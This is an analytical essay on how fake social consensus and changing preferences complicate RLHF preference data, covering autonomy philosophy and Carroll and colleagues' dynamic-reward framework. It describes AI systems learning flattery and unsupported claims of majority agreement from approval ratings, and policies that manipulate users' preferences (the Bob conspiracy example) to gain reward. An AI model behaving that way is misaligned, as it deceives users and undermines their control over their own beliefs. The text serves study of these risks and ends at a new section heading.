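A model trained on user approval might also learn to say that others agree when it has no evidence that they do. Suppose two replies are identical except that one adds "most residents support this", and raters prefer the reply with that claim 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that reply scores 0.2 points higher. With the penalty strength of 0.1 from the earlier example, a model that started out equally likely to include or omit the claim would include it 88% of the time after training. This could happen without anyone intending it, and users would then hear about a majority that may not exist.

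Direct evidence for this incentive seems to be lacking, but there is evidence that approval rewards related behaviour. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had learned to flatter users partly from their thumbs-up ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chat system in commercial use, reports that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The system's developers concluded that models that predict these ratings were unsuitable as a direct training target and used their predictions only as one of several scores for ranking replies.

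*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings of conversations with Claude that could weaken users' control over their own beliefs, values or actions. Users rated these conversations favourably, so training a model on such ratings could encourage more conversations of this kind. However, the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

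Claims of agreement may also not spread this way. A rater who knows the town may spot a false claim and choose the other reply. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of answers on public policy when the researchers explicitly steered the model towards them and in 8.8% when they did not. The most frequent cues were appeals to fear, attacks on other groups and appeals to guilt.

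The most likely form of AI-manufactured social proof may be a reassuring remark such as "many people feel the way you do". It flatters the user, is nearly impossible to check, and may often be true. A developer could test whether a reward model favors such remarks by adding an unsupported claim of agreement to one of two otherwise identical replies and comparing their scores. AI judges are worth testing the same way, since some sided with an alleged majority when the prompt mentioned one.

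## Whether an influenced preference still has a claim

After the street feed has influenced the raters, the developer has many sincere labels for reply A, some of which would have gone to reply B if nobody had invented the residents in the feed. Whether those labels should still count depends partly on what the developer wanted from the raters.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes and wants. Or they may exercise authority, meaning their answers give the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not the answers are correct.

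Developers rarely state which role they have in mind, but their methods give some indication. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning their InstructGPT models to their own preferences, and when choosing raters, they counted agreement with themselves below 75% against a candidate. Coyne classes this as extension. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. This is closer to evidence.

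### What a fake crowd damages in each role

If the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgment to more cases, a rater whose answer changes because of the feed has made a mistake. The designers can overrule her without wronging her. They can also find the mistake by comparing her labels with their own, unless they have been reading the same feed.

The influence weakens evidence about facts more, because that evidence depends on raters judging independently. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each rater is independently right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Suppose 101 raters are asked whether closing the street would reduce accidents, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. If half of the raters have seen a feed that lowers their chance of being right to 50%, the figure falls to about 85%.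 If all of them have seen it, the majority is right only half the time. If the feed lowered every rater's chance below 50%, a larger group would be more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

Labels can remain good evidence of what a community currently wants, as long as the feed reached the raters and the rest of the town to the same extent. But their reliability also depends on how the question is worded. Coyne suggests that developers who want to learn about community standards could ask raters whether most people would find a reply offensive. Answers to such questions are especially vulnerable to synthetic consensus, because the feed misinforms raters about what other people think. A rater who still dislikes the closure may report that the town wants it.

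Raters' authority is harder to damage. Officials must still count the vote of someone who believed a false leaflet, even if they know better. Coyne bases raters' authority on their being a random or representative sample of the public, a kind of "mini-legislature", and on the developer's agreement to defer to them. Neither changes when some raters read a feed of manufactured social proof. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* examines the related problem that political institutions would lack legitimacy if legitimacy required more self-knowledge than most citizens have. Similarly, a developer who gave a say only to raters who understood where their opinions came from would exclude most raters.

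Still, residents get to decide because the choice should be theirs, and an operator who shifts the majority takes away part of it. This matters more for shared decisions than for private ones. A resident may spend her Saturdays on a car-free street for any reason she likes, but her vote on closing the street also affects the neighbour who has to drive along it to reach a clinic. He can fairly complain if fake accounts tipped the vote against him, even if every voter was sincere.

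Coyne recommends dividing rating tasks into parts and deciding which role raters should play in each. Whether traffic would move to the side roads is a question of fact, but reasonable people disagree about how to weigh quiet against access, and Coyne thinks it is inappropriate to treat raters as evidence there. The feed's influence could therefore make labels nearly worthless on the traffic question without taking away the residents' right to decide how much quiet matters.

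### When a preference with a social cause is a person's own

A person's authority over her own affairs presumably covers preferences that are really hers, and philosophers have proposed several tests for which ones are. To compare the tests, suppose a resident, Rosa, was undecided about closing the street, saw the feed, and now sincerely wants it closed.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides he does not want them. The fox has an adaptive preference, formed by adjusting to limited options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that Elster distinguishes this from learning, since the fox has discovered nothing about the grapes. An unconscious process, working "behind the back" of the person, has removed a desire that was uncomfortable to keep.

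Synthetic consensus could directly produce sour grapes. If Rosa had wanted to keep the street open but came to believe that everyone else supported the closure, she might have decided that she had never much liked driving there, even though the street could still have stayed open. But she may equally have reasoned that so many residents were probably right, and Elster's unconscious process doesn't describe that. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that Elster has not properly explained why adaptive preferences undermine autonomy. Colburn attributes the loss of autonomy to covert influence, meaning influence whose explanation the person is necessarily unaware of. This seems to fit Rosa better, since she would not have reasoned this way if she had known that the residents were invented.

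Harry Frankfurt looked at how a person's desires fit together rather than where they came from. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he contrasts an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but wishes he did not, with a willing addict, who is glad to want it. The willing addict endorses his craving with a higher-order desire, which is a desire about what to desire. This distinction works well as a test for compliance. A rater who chooses reply A to fit in, but wishes she cared less about fitting in, resembles the unwilling addict.

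Rosa, however, wants the closure and is happy to want it, so she passes Frankfurt's test. So would someone in whom a hypnotist had installed both a desire and its endorsement, which is a common objection to Frankfurt's view. Frankfurt accepted this consequence. In a passage quoted in Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025), he writes that if a person's desires are well integrated and wholehearted, "it makes no difference" to moral responsibility how the person acquired them. This is hard to accept for preference data, because it would mean that a feed could not make people's preferences any less their own as long as it left them with no reservations. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Manipulated Agents* suggests that Frankfurt could deny that manipulated people really identify with their new desires, but the test would then depend on how people acquired their desires.

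Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, makes history central. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions for a desire to be autonomous, which amount to the following:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. This lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
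3. The person's reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Rosa would probably fail Christman's test. If someone had told her, while her opinion was changing, that one operator had written all those enthusiastic posts, she would have stopped treating them as a reason. A resident who changed her mind after an honest survey would have had no such reason to resist the change. Christman's test therefore distinguishes preferences shaped by real agreement from those shaped by fake agreement, which Frankfurt's does not.

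The result depends on how the process is described to Rosa. She noticed that many residents seemed to like the idea, and she was content to be guided by them. She would have objected only to the true description. A later version of Christman's test requires the history to be "adequately described", a phrase quoted in Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009). An adequate description of synthetic consensus would surely have to mention that the crowd was fake.

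Paul Benson raises a more serious objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes his example of a successful student who has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she regularly feels bad about her looks. Benson doubts that she would have resisted these standards even if she had known how she was acquiring them. Years of exposure to a feed might work the same way. If so, the most effective influence would also be the most likely to pass a test based on whether the person would have resisted it had they known.

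Mele's own view sets a weaker requirement for a preference's origins. According to Weimer, Mele holds that a person is compelled to have a value if, among other things, it reached her by bypassing her capacities for control over her mental life and she is practically unable to get rid of it. His examples are drastic, such as a kind person who receives the values of a ruthless killer overnight. Rosa's social media feed did nothing like that to her, since she thought about what she read and can still change her mind. Repetition comes closer to bypassing her control, because it can make an opinion feel popular without any reasoning on her part. But Mele's conditions describe an extreme kind of failure, and a preference could be defective without meeting them.

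Mele also distinguishes acquiring a desire from keeping it. In one of his examples, an addiction specialist deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin for research, later decides that she should stop, and finds that she cannot. She developed the desire autonomously but no longer has it autonomously. Conversely, it seems that a preference that began with a deception could become a person's own if she later examined it and decided to keep it.

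### Whether people can steer the change

All of these tests concern one person's desires. A developer of AI systems also has to decide which ways of changing people's values are acceptable. In *Premise one*, the first of a series of posts on this problem, Ammann (2023) argues that values are malleable. Later in the series, Ammann argues that whether a change is legitimate depends on how it happens, not on whether the new values are good. Ammann gives most weight to how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or reverse it.

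Ammann illustrates this with people who come to love jazz. One person suspects there is something valuable in it and spends weeks listening attentively. Another joins a cult that instils a love of jazz with drugs and coercive persuasion. A third comes to love it through a recommender system that keeps suggesting videos about jazz. Ammann treats this third case as ambiguous, and it is the one Rosa most resembles. She can close the app whenever she likes, but she can't correct for an influence she doesn't know about.

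Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, also separate permissible change from manipulation and point out that people have preferences about how their preferences change. A developer could ask raters about these preferences directly. Many would presumably say they are happy to learn from their neighbours but do not want invented ones to influence them.

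It is harder to tell which kind of change has taken place. *Who's in Charge?* attempts this for conversations with Claude. Its classification instructions count it as a sign of distortion if a user adopts a moral position and later describes having been "talked into" it, but only if the user connects the regret or discomfort to the AI's influence. This avoids treating every change of mind as damage, but it would miss Rosa, who has no regrets because she does not know that anything happened.

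There may also be nobody to blame for the influence. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* discusses cases in which something other than an agent changes a person. A feedback loop between a model and its users could be one such case if the model's advice shifted residents' opinions without anyone intending it. If the feed is a problem because people could not steer the change, the same problem can arise without an operator.

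### Adaptive preferences and the risk of dismissing people

Most of the debate about adaptive preferences concerns people with far fewer options than Rosa. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who thought her husband's abuse was painful and bad but also part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum and Amartya Sen argue that people in such circumstances may come to accept too little, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how well their lives are going. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that this is a common reason for rejecting happiness as an account of wellbeing.

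In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She recognises that this means going against what many women seem to want for themselves. Her partial answer to the charge of paternalism is that governments should aim to give people capabilities, such as the ability to leave an abusive marriage, and let each person choose whether to use them.

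Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, also warns against making good social conditions part of the definition of autonomy, as some philosophers do. This definition implies that oppressed people are not autonomous and invites others to overrule them. Khader argues that it can entrench the view that they are poor judges of their own interests. In her view, what looks like a mistake on their part is often a correct judgment about how a change would affect them. She cites Uma Narayan's example of women who veil partly because they depend on income from a shrine that attracts people because the women are visibly pure. Closing the shrine might oppose an oppressive practice, but it would also take away the women's living.

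Something similar could happen with preference data. Suppose residents of a poor district want to keep a street open because their only bus uses it, and a network of fake accounts happens to be campaigning for the same thing. A developer who discarded the district's labels as a product of the campaign would lose both the residents' votes and the information about the bus.

A defender of adaptive preferences can argue that many of them are rational. Someone who wanted to be a concert violinist, lacked the talent and grew to love teaching has adjusted to the options available, and there is nothing wrong with the result. On this view, the person's own appraisal of the preference after reflection distinguishes a sensible adaptation from sour grapes. Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would deny adaptive preferences all normative significance.

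This defence is weaker for Rosa than for the violin teacher, because the teacher adapted to real circumstances while Rosa responded to a crowd that did not exist. Khader's warning still matters, because a developer seldom knows whose preferences the feed changed and may be tempted to suspect the raters whose answers look wrong.

### The debunking argument and its limits

The most direct argument for ignoring Rosa's preference is that it rests on a false belief:

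1. Rosa wants the closure because she believes that most residents support it.
2. This belief is false, and the operator would have created it whatever the residents thought.
3. A preference that depends on a belief loses its support if the belief turns out to be unfounded.
4. Rosa's preference therefore gives the developer no reason to favour reply A.

The encyclopedia entry *Preferences* presents a general version of this objection, that preferences resulting from brainwashing or false information should not help determine what is rational or right. The entry adds that if preferences must first meet some other standard, value cannot simply be reduced to what people prefer. A developer who discards Rosa's label already relies on such a standard and should be able to state it.

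The usual reply is that a bad origin does not make a preference bad. Someone might take up swimming because of a false rumour that it cures baldness and then find good reasons to continue. Rosa may have become interested in the closure because of the fake crowd and later noticed how narrow the pavements are. If so, her preference no longer depends on the belief, and the third step does not apply to it.

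Even where the argument succeeds, it doesn't give the developer grounds for changing Rosa's label to B. If her only reason for wanting the closure disappears, she is undecided again.

The argument also applies to fewer people than saw the feed. Under the working assumption of a ten-point shift, which seemed reasonable, 50% of the raters who saw the feed choose A, and 40% would have chosen A without it. If the feed pushed nobody towards B, only one in five of these raters' votes for A depends on it, so someone who dismissed all of those votes would be wrong about four in five of them.

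The debunking argument is strongest when the developer uses labels as evidence, because a label is weak evidence if the reasons behind it are bad. It is weaker when raters are exercising authority, because they don't need good reasons to have that authority. Rosa's neighbours could point out that she was deceived and try to persuade her, but the deception would not entitle them or a developer to decide for her.

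### Four versions of one preference

Suppose Rosa sincerely chooses reply A in each of the following cases. She endorses her preference every time, so Frankfurt's test gives the same result in all of them. For the other two tests, the answers given are what she would probably say, since details of her history could change them.

| How Rosa came to prefer A | Would she accept how the preference arose? | Does it still depend on a false belief? |
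|---|---|---|
| Real agreement | Yes | No |
| Fake agreement that matches real opinion | Not if she knew about the accounts | No, but only by luck |
| Fake agreement that changed a taste | Not if she knew about the accounts | Probably not |
| Fake agreement, later exposed, with the preference kept | No | Not if she has reconsidered |

In the case of real agreement, an honest survey finds that 60% of residents favour the closure, and Rosa is persuaded. Her preference is fully her own by any of these standards. But because it partly reflects what her neighbours think, it may add little information, and it is weaker evidence that the closure is wise than an opinion she had formed independently.

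Suppose the residents in the feed are invented, but a survey would have found the same 60% support. Rosa is then right about her neighbours by luck. If she learned both facts, she would probably resent the deception but keep her preference, since the survey would have given her the same reason for it. A developer would seem to gain nothing by correcting it. This holds only if the 60% formed their opinions without the feed. If an operator had first used fake accounts to persuade most of the town, the accounts' later agreement with real opinion would justify nothing.

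A change of taste is harder to judge. Suppose the town has already held several car-free weekends and Rosa found them dull. The feed convinced her that everyone else was enjoying them, so she kept going, and now she enjoys them too. Learning that the crowd was fake would not show her pleasure to be mistaken, because it isn't a belief about the crowd. Experience also provided some check on the feed's influence, since she could have gone on finding the weekends dull. It seems to have provided a similar check in Salganik and Watts's falsified music market. Rosa's earlier self might object to the change, and whether that self or her present one should count is a further question.

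This defence does not work if the street has never been closed. Rosa's liking for the closure is then mostly a prediction that she would enjoy it, which she bases on the invented residents. The debunking argument applies to a prediction in a way it does not apply to enjoyment. Most raters in the street example are probably in this position.

In the last case, a local newspaper exposes the accounts and Rosa still wants the closure. She fails Christman's original test because she would have resisted the process that shaped her preference, but she passes his revised test because she does not feel alienated from the desire itself after reflecting on its history. Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, had already noted that these two attitudes can differ, since a person might love being able to play the piano but hate the way a teacher taught it. The revised test seems better in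 this case. Rosa knows what happened and has made up her mind, and still discounting her preference because of the operator's deception would give the operator more importance than she does.

A person can keep a preference without having reconsidered it, though. Participants in Wu's experiment gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made, and Rosa might do the same. There would be stronger evidence that she had reconsidered if she could name considerations that the feed had not supplied, or if she still chose A several weeks after the exposure. Most influenced raters never get the chance to do either because nobody tells them which accounts were fake, so a developer can only guess which preferences they would keep if they knew.

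## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Rosa was undecided about closing the street before she saw the feed. She now wants it closed, and she may change her mind again next year. Even if a developer accepted each of these attitudes as her own, a model could not follow all of them. The same problem arises without deception whenever someone decides for a person whose preferences will later change. Philosophers mostly discuss people who choose for their own later selves. AI researchers have more recently asked what a system should aim for when its actions can change what its users want.

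### Choosing for a later self

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he expects his ideals to fade. He therefore signs a document that gives the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit suggests that she could reasonably think she made her promise to the young man, and that the older man can't release her from it.

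In Parfit's view, a person's relation to a later self matters to the degree that the two share memories, beliefs and character, so a person may reasonably care less about a distant self with whom they will have little in common. Arif Ahmed objects that someone who discounts later selves this way can be exploited, because they may accept a series of trades that each look good at the time but together leave them worse off. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, replies that being exploitable does not make a person irrational.

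Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who knows that she would prefer to be single if she married and to be married if she stayed single. Bykvist argues that only her feelings about a life while she is leading it count. Suppose that, once married, she would give marriage 6 out of 10 and single life 7, but if she stayed single, she would give single life 4 and marriage 9. Only the 6 and the 4 count, so she should marry, even though she will then prefer to be single.

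This rule seems to favour whichever choice produces the more contented person, even if the contentment comes from a drug or a cult. Bykvist could reply that he is asking only what is good for the person who chooses, and that a life can be good for someone even if it would be wrong to push them into it. That is a fair defence of a theory of prudence, but a developer also needs to know when it is wrong to push someone into a life that would be good for them.

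Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, doubts that decision theory can handle big decisions, such as whether to have a child. Such a decision changes the person who will judge the result, so there is no fixed set of preferences to satisfy. She compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones, and ordinary decisions are the middle-sized ones. One objection is that people have to make big decisions anyway and would like to make them well. She could answer that needing a method does not show that one exists. She also distinguishes opting for a big change from drifting into it by small steps, without ever facing it as a decision. Residents who read the street feed for months would be drifting.

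L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives another reason for doubt. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people something they could not have learned any other way and change what they care about. Someone who has never had a child cannot know how much she would value being a parent, so she cannot use that value in deciding whether to become one. Critics respond that she can treat her future values as uncertain and estimate them from other parents' experience. Paul answers that such a decision would not be authentic, because it would rest on evidence about other people instead of the person's own view of her life. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, ask whether people have any preferences on which to base such decisions, which is close to the worry that raters construct their preferences while rating.

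Pettigrew is more optimistic. He compares a person to a company whose members are their past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. The present self should use its own beliefs about what will happen but average the values of all the selves:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here Uᵢ is the value that self i places on an outcome, αᵢ is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. A self can get more weight if it is psychologically close to the present self, shares its values, or made sacrifices that benefit it. For decisions that involve no change in values, such as whether to take an umbrella, the rule gives the same answers as ordinary decision theory.

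One objection is that the average can rank the same two options differently depending on how finely someone describes them. For example, the case for adopting a child could depend on whether the calculation treats "becoming a parent" as a single outcome or distinguishes an introverted child from an extroverted one. Pettigrew replies that the description should be detailed enough to include everything any of the selves will ever care about. This seems right in principle, but few people could write such a description.

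The weights are a bigger difficulty for influenced preferences. A self whose values come from a fake crowd still gets a share of the vote. A cult may change someone so much that they have little in common with their earlier self, which would justify a small weight. But the street feed changed one of Rosa's opinions and not her memories, character or other values, so by these criteria her influenced self would get nearly full weight.

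### A decision process in which the rewards change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Reinforcement learning usually treats the world as a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward over a number of steps called the horizon.

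In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, the person who does the scoring can change too. It has five parts, written M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of possible cognitive states of the person. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the AI system can take.
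- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a will move the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

A person in one cognitive state can score steps that take place while they are in another. People often do this, for instance when they say how they would want to be treated if they developed dementia. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Somebody then has to choose which state's scores to use.

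Influence can be defined by comparison with a policy of doing nothing. The natural reward evolution is the way the person's cognitive state would develop if the system never acted. A policy influences the person if it makes any other development more or less likely.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Bob starts in his natural state. Showing him the theories puts him in an influenced state for the next step, and doing nothing puts him in his natural state. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 points to each step in which the system does nothing and −100 to each step in which it shows him the theories. In his influenced state, he gives −100 when the system does nothing and +100 when it shows him the theories.

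The best policy depends on which Bob does the scoring. Over H steps, three possible objectives are:

- **Initial reward:** Bob's cognitive state at the start, θ₀, scores every step.
- **Real-time reward:** Bob's cognitive state at the time, θₜ, scores each step.
- **Final reward:** Bob's cognitive state at the end, θ_H, scores every step.

Each cell below gives Bob's total score if the system always does nothing, followed by his total if it always shows him conspiracy theories. No mixture of the two actions gives a total above the higher of these.

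| Steps | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / −100 | 10 / −100 | 10 / 100 |
| 2 | 20 / −200 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 200 |
| 3 | 30 / −300 | 30 / 100 | 30 / 300 |
| 4 | 40 / −400 | 40 / 200 | 40 / 400 |

Under initial reward, the system always leaves Bob alone. Under final reward, it turns him into a conspiracy theorist even if it has only one step, because the influenced Bob does the scoring. Under real-time reward, it starts influencing him once it has three steps, because natural Bob's objection subtracts 100 points once and influenced Bob then adds 100 points for every further step.

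Carroll and colleagues argue that this result shows the conspiracy theories are good for Bob, by making him much happier, only if a point from one version of him is worth the same as a point from another. They say no current method of learning rewards can guarantee this. If natural Bob could protect himself by strengthening his objection to −1,000, influenced Bob could respond by raising his own score.

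We can also apply the philosophers' rules to Bob if we take the points at face value. Under Bykvist's rule, the system should turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because influenced Bob gives his own life 100 points a step and natural Bob gives his only 10. Under Pettigrew's rule, the answer depends on the weight w given to Bob's original self. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100w + 100(1 − w) per step and leaving him alone scores 10, so the system should leave him alone only if his original self has more than 45% of the weight.

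Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, while energized Diana is glad of them and would want to get them even when tired. The numbers are exactly the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would side with natural Bob, the original self, and with energized Diana, the changed self. No formula that uses only the numbers can give both answers.

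### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the three in the table, and find a problem with each. They also note which existing methods each resembles, although these comparisons rely on simplifying assumptions.

**Real-time reward** lets the person who lives through each moment judge it. Recommender systems use a similar reward when they apply reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time. This sounds fair, but it lets a system raise its score by changing people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple class of cases in which the person can change only once. They prove that if the changed person can be kept more satisfied in the long run than the original one, every optimal policy will change them when the horizon is long enough.

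**Final reward** relies on hindsight, which is often better informed. Ordinary RLHF resembles it, because raters compare replies after reading them. But final reward ignores every earlier objection, so it gives a system the most freedom to influence people. Raters can prefer a reply because it is good, or because flattery or a confident tone persuaded them that it is.

**Initial reward** scores everything by the person's starting preferences. This appears to remove any reason to change the person, since later changes cannot raise the score. A developer who learns a reward model once and then trains a system on it for long interactions comes close to using it. Initial reward can lock people into the preferences they started with. For example, a therapy chatbot will encourage unhealthy thought patterns that a user endorses at the start, even if the user would have come to question them. It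 can also push people away from their starting preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. To satisfy his initial preference, the system has to push him into poetry and keep him there.

**Natural shifts reward** scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time without the system. This lets people grow, but only as much as they would have anyway. Derek would have kept his ambition even without encouragement, so under this objective he also ends up miserable as a poet.

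**Constrained real-time reward** allows only policies that leave the natural evolution of preferences unchanged, and picks the one with the best real-time score. This rules out all influence, which is too strict for a tutor or a therapist, whose job is partly to change people. In most of the paper's examples, the system ends up doing nothing.

**Myopic reward** looks only one step ahead, so the system cannot plan to change someone for the sake of later reward. The system will still use influence that brings immediate reward, such as clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, but a longer horizon also gives a system time to find slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging addictive habits. Myopic reward does not lead the system to influence natural Bob, but if Bob is already influenced, it keeps him that way.

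**Privileged reward** picks one set of preferences as correct and uses it throughout. This is fine if the choice is right, but someone has to make it. One proposed way is to use the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought more clearly. As Derek's case shows, satisfying a chosen set of preferences can also require changing the person who has them.

**ParetoUD**, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable: in every cognitive state they could reach, the person must rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system may choose any that cannot be improved for the person in one state without making it worse for them in another. This permits influence the person would welcome in every state, such as lessons they would value both as a beginner and as a graduate. But a policy fails if, in even one state,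 the person would rate it below doing nothing, so for both Bob and Diana, only doing nothing passes.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective either risks undesirable influence or is impractically cautious, and that a simple solution may not exist. They don't prove that no better objective is possible. Their examples are tiny, and each shows only that an objective can fail, not how often it would. Better data probably wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the analysis already assumes that the system knows every version of the person's reward function and how each arises. They remain fairly hopeful, since people without a theory of how to help friends whose preferences change still manage to do it.

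### Work since 2024

Kanwal and Tran (2026) respond directly to this result in *Constructive Alignment*. They accept that manipulation, lock-in and excessive caution all follow from the choice of which preferences to count, and that the aim of alignment is underdetermined until somebody makes that choice. They argue that developers should therefore judge how people's preferences develop, not just find a policy that all versions of a person can tolerate. This still leaves open which developments are good.

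*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much moral preferences change over short periods. It analysed the choices of 404 people who took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on pairs with difficult trade-offs. Models trained on individuals' choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

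Some participants took fewer of the patients' characteristics into account as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right and recommend also collecting people's reasons. Reasons would help, although Wu's experiment is a reason not to trust them too much. The kidney study also suggests that if the same raters were asked again after the street feed stopped, many of their answers would have changed for reasons unrelated to the feed. A developer would need a comparison group that never saw it.

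Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine what happens when everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values. In their model, circumstances keep changing and people gradually adapt their values to them. The assistant follows a running average of what its user used to value, and it pulls the user back towards that average. For a single user, the distance between the user's values and the ones that would suit current circumstances settles at

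lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

where v is how fast circumstances change, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and w is how quickly the user adapts. With the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the user ends up 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull, the lag would be 20 steps, and with an assistant that updated five times as fast, it would be 24. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend assistants that keep up with their users, and they cite Paul and Pettigrew as reasons not to freeze people's current values.

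The model assumes that some set of values suits the circumstances and that people learn it from experience. It does not account for an operator who fakes those circumstances. If a swarm misled residents about what their town valued, an assistant that updated slowly would slow the harmful change just as it slows useful ones, and an assistant that updated quickly would soon treat the influenced values as the user's own. Fast updating is therefore good advice only where people are mostly learning from real circumstances.

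### When a third party has acted first

Carroll and colleagues study influence by the AI system itself. With synthetic consensus, somebody else may have changed people's preferences before training began. Their paper does not analyse this case, but applying its definitions here gives worse results than in the original example.

Suppose a swarm has already turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one whatever the assistant does. The assistant can still show him conspiracy theories, which influenced Bob scores at +100 points a step, or do nothing, which he scores at −100. Initial, real-time, final and myopic reward all use influenced Bob's scores, so they all favour showing him conspiracy theories. Natural shifts reward does too, because Bob would still be influenced without the assistant. The constraint in constrained real-time reward no longer rules anything out, since nothing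 the assistant does changes how Bob's preferences develop. Even ParetoUD allows showing him conspiracy theories, because natural Bob, the only version who could have objected, can no longer occur.

When Bob started out natural, five of these seven objectives left him alone. Now that the swarm has already reached him, none of them does. Only privileged reward can still protect him, and only if someone has decided that natural Bob's preferences are the correct ones. A developer could also add natural Bob to the versions of him that ParetoUD takes into account, and his veto would then make the assistant do nothing. But the developer would again have to know what Bob was like before the swarm reached him and decide that his earlier view still matters.

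The definition of influence also gives odd results here. It compares what the assistant does with what would happen if the assistant did nothing, which includes what the swarm does. An assistant that goes along with the swarm therefore does not count as influencing Bob, but one that managed to persuade him that the conspiracy theories were false would.

The same thing can happen with preference data. A developer who worries that a model is changing residents' views might compare people who use it with people who don't. Suppose the street feed has raised support for closing the street from 40% to 50%, everyone in town has seen the feed, and the model has had no effect. Half of each group will support the closure. The comparison will correctly show no effect from the model, but it won't reveal the ten-point shift caused by the feed.

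The developer would like to know what residents would have preferred without the model or the swarm, but cannot observe this directly. Answers from before the campaign come closest, if somebody collected them and knows when the campaign began. But they leave out everything residents have since learned from honest sources, such as the results of a traffic survey. People who never saw the feed could serve as a comparison group, but they may have friends who did see it, or they may seldom go online and differ from their neighbours in other ways. The 40% figure in the invented example is trustworthy because chance determined who saw the feed, whereas a real operator would pick the audience most likely to be persuaded.

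It is also unclear what would have happened without the swarm. Real campaigners might have praised the closure instead of the fake residents, or the subject might never have come up. Each possibility implies a different baseline, and the developer has to choose between them for reasons outside the data.

Revealing who ran the accounts that influenced a person may still be acceptable to every version of that person. Influenced Bob might resent any attempt to talk him out of his beliefs, but Rosa has no particular attachment to the accounts that persuaded her. If an assistant could reliably tell her that one operator ran them all, both her current self and her self before the feed would probably want to know. Telling her would then pass the test of unambiguous desirability, although arguing her out of supporting the closure might not. The test could still fail for residents so committed to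 the closure that they would rather not find out.

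## Idealizing: what people would prefer under better conditions

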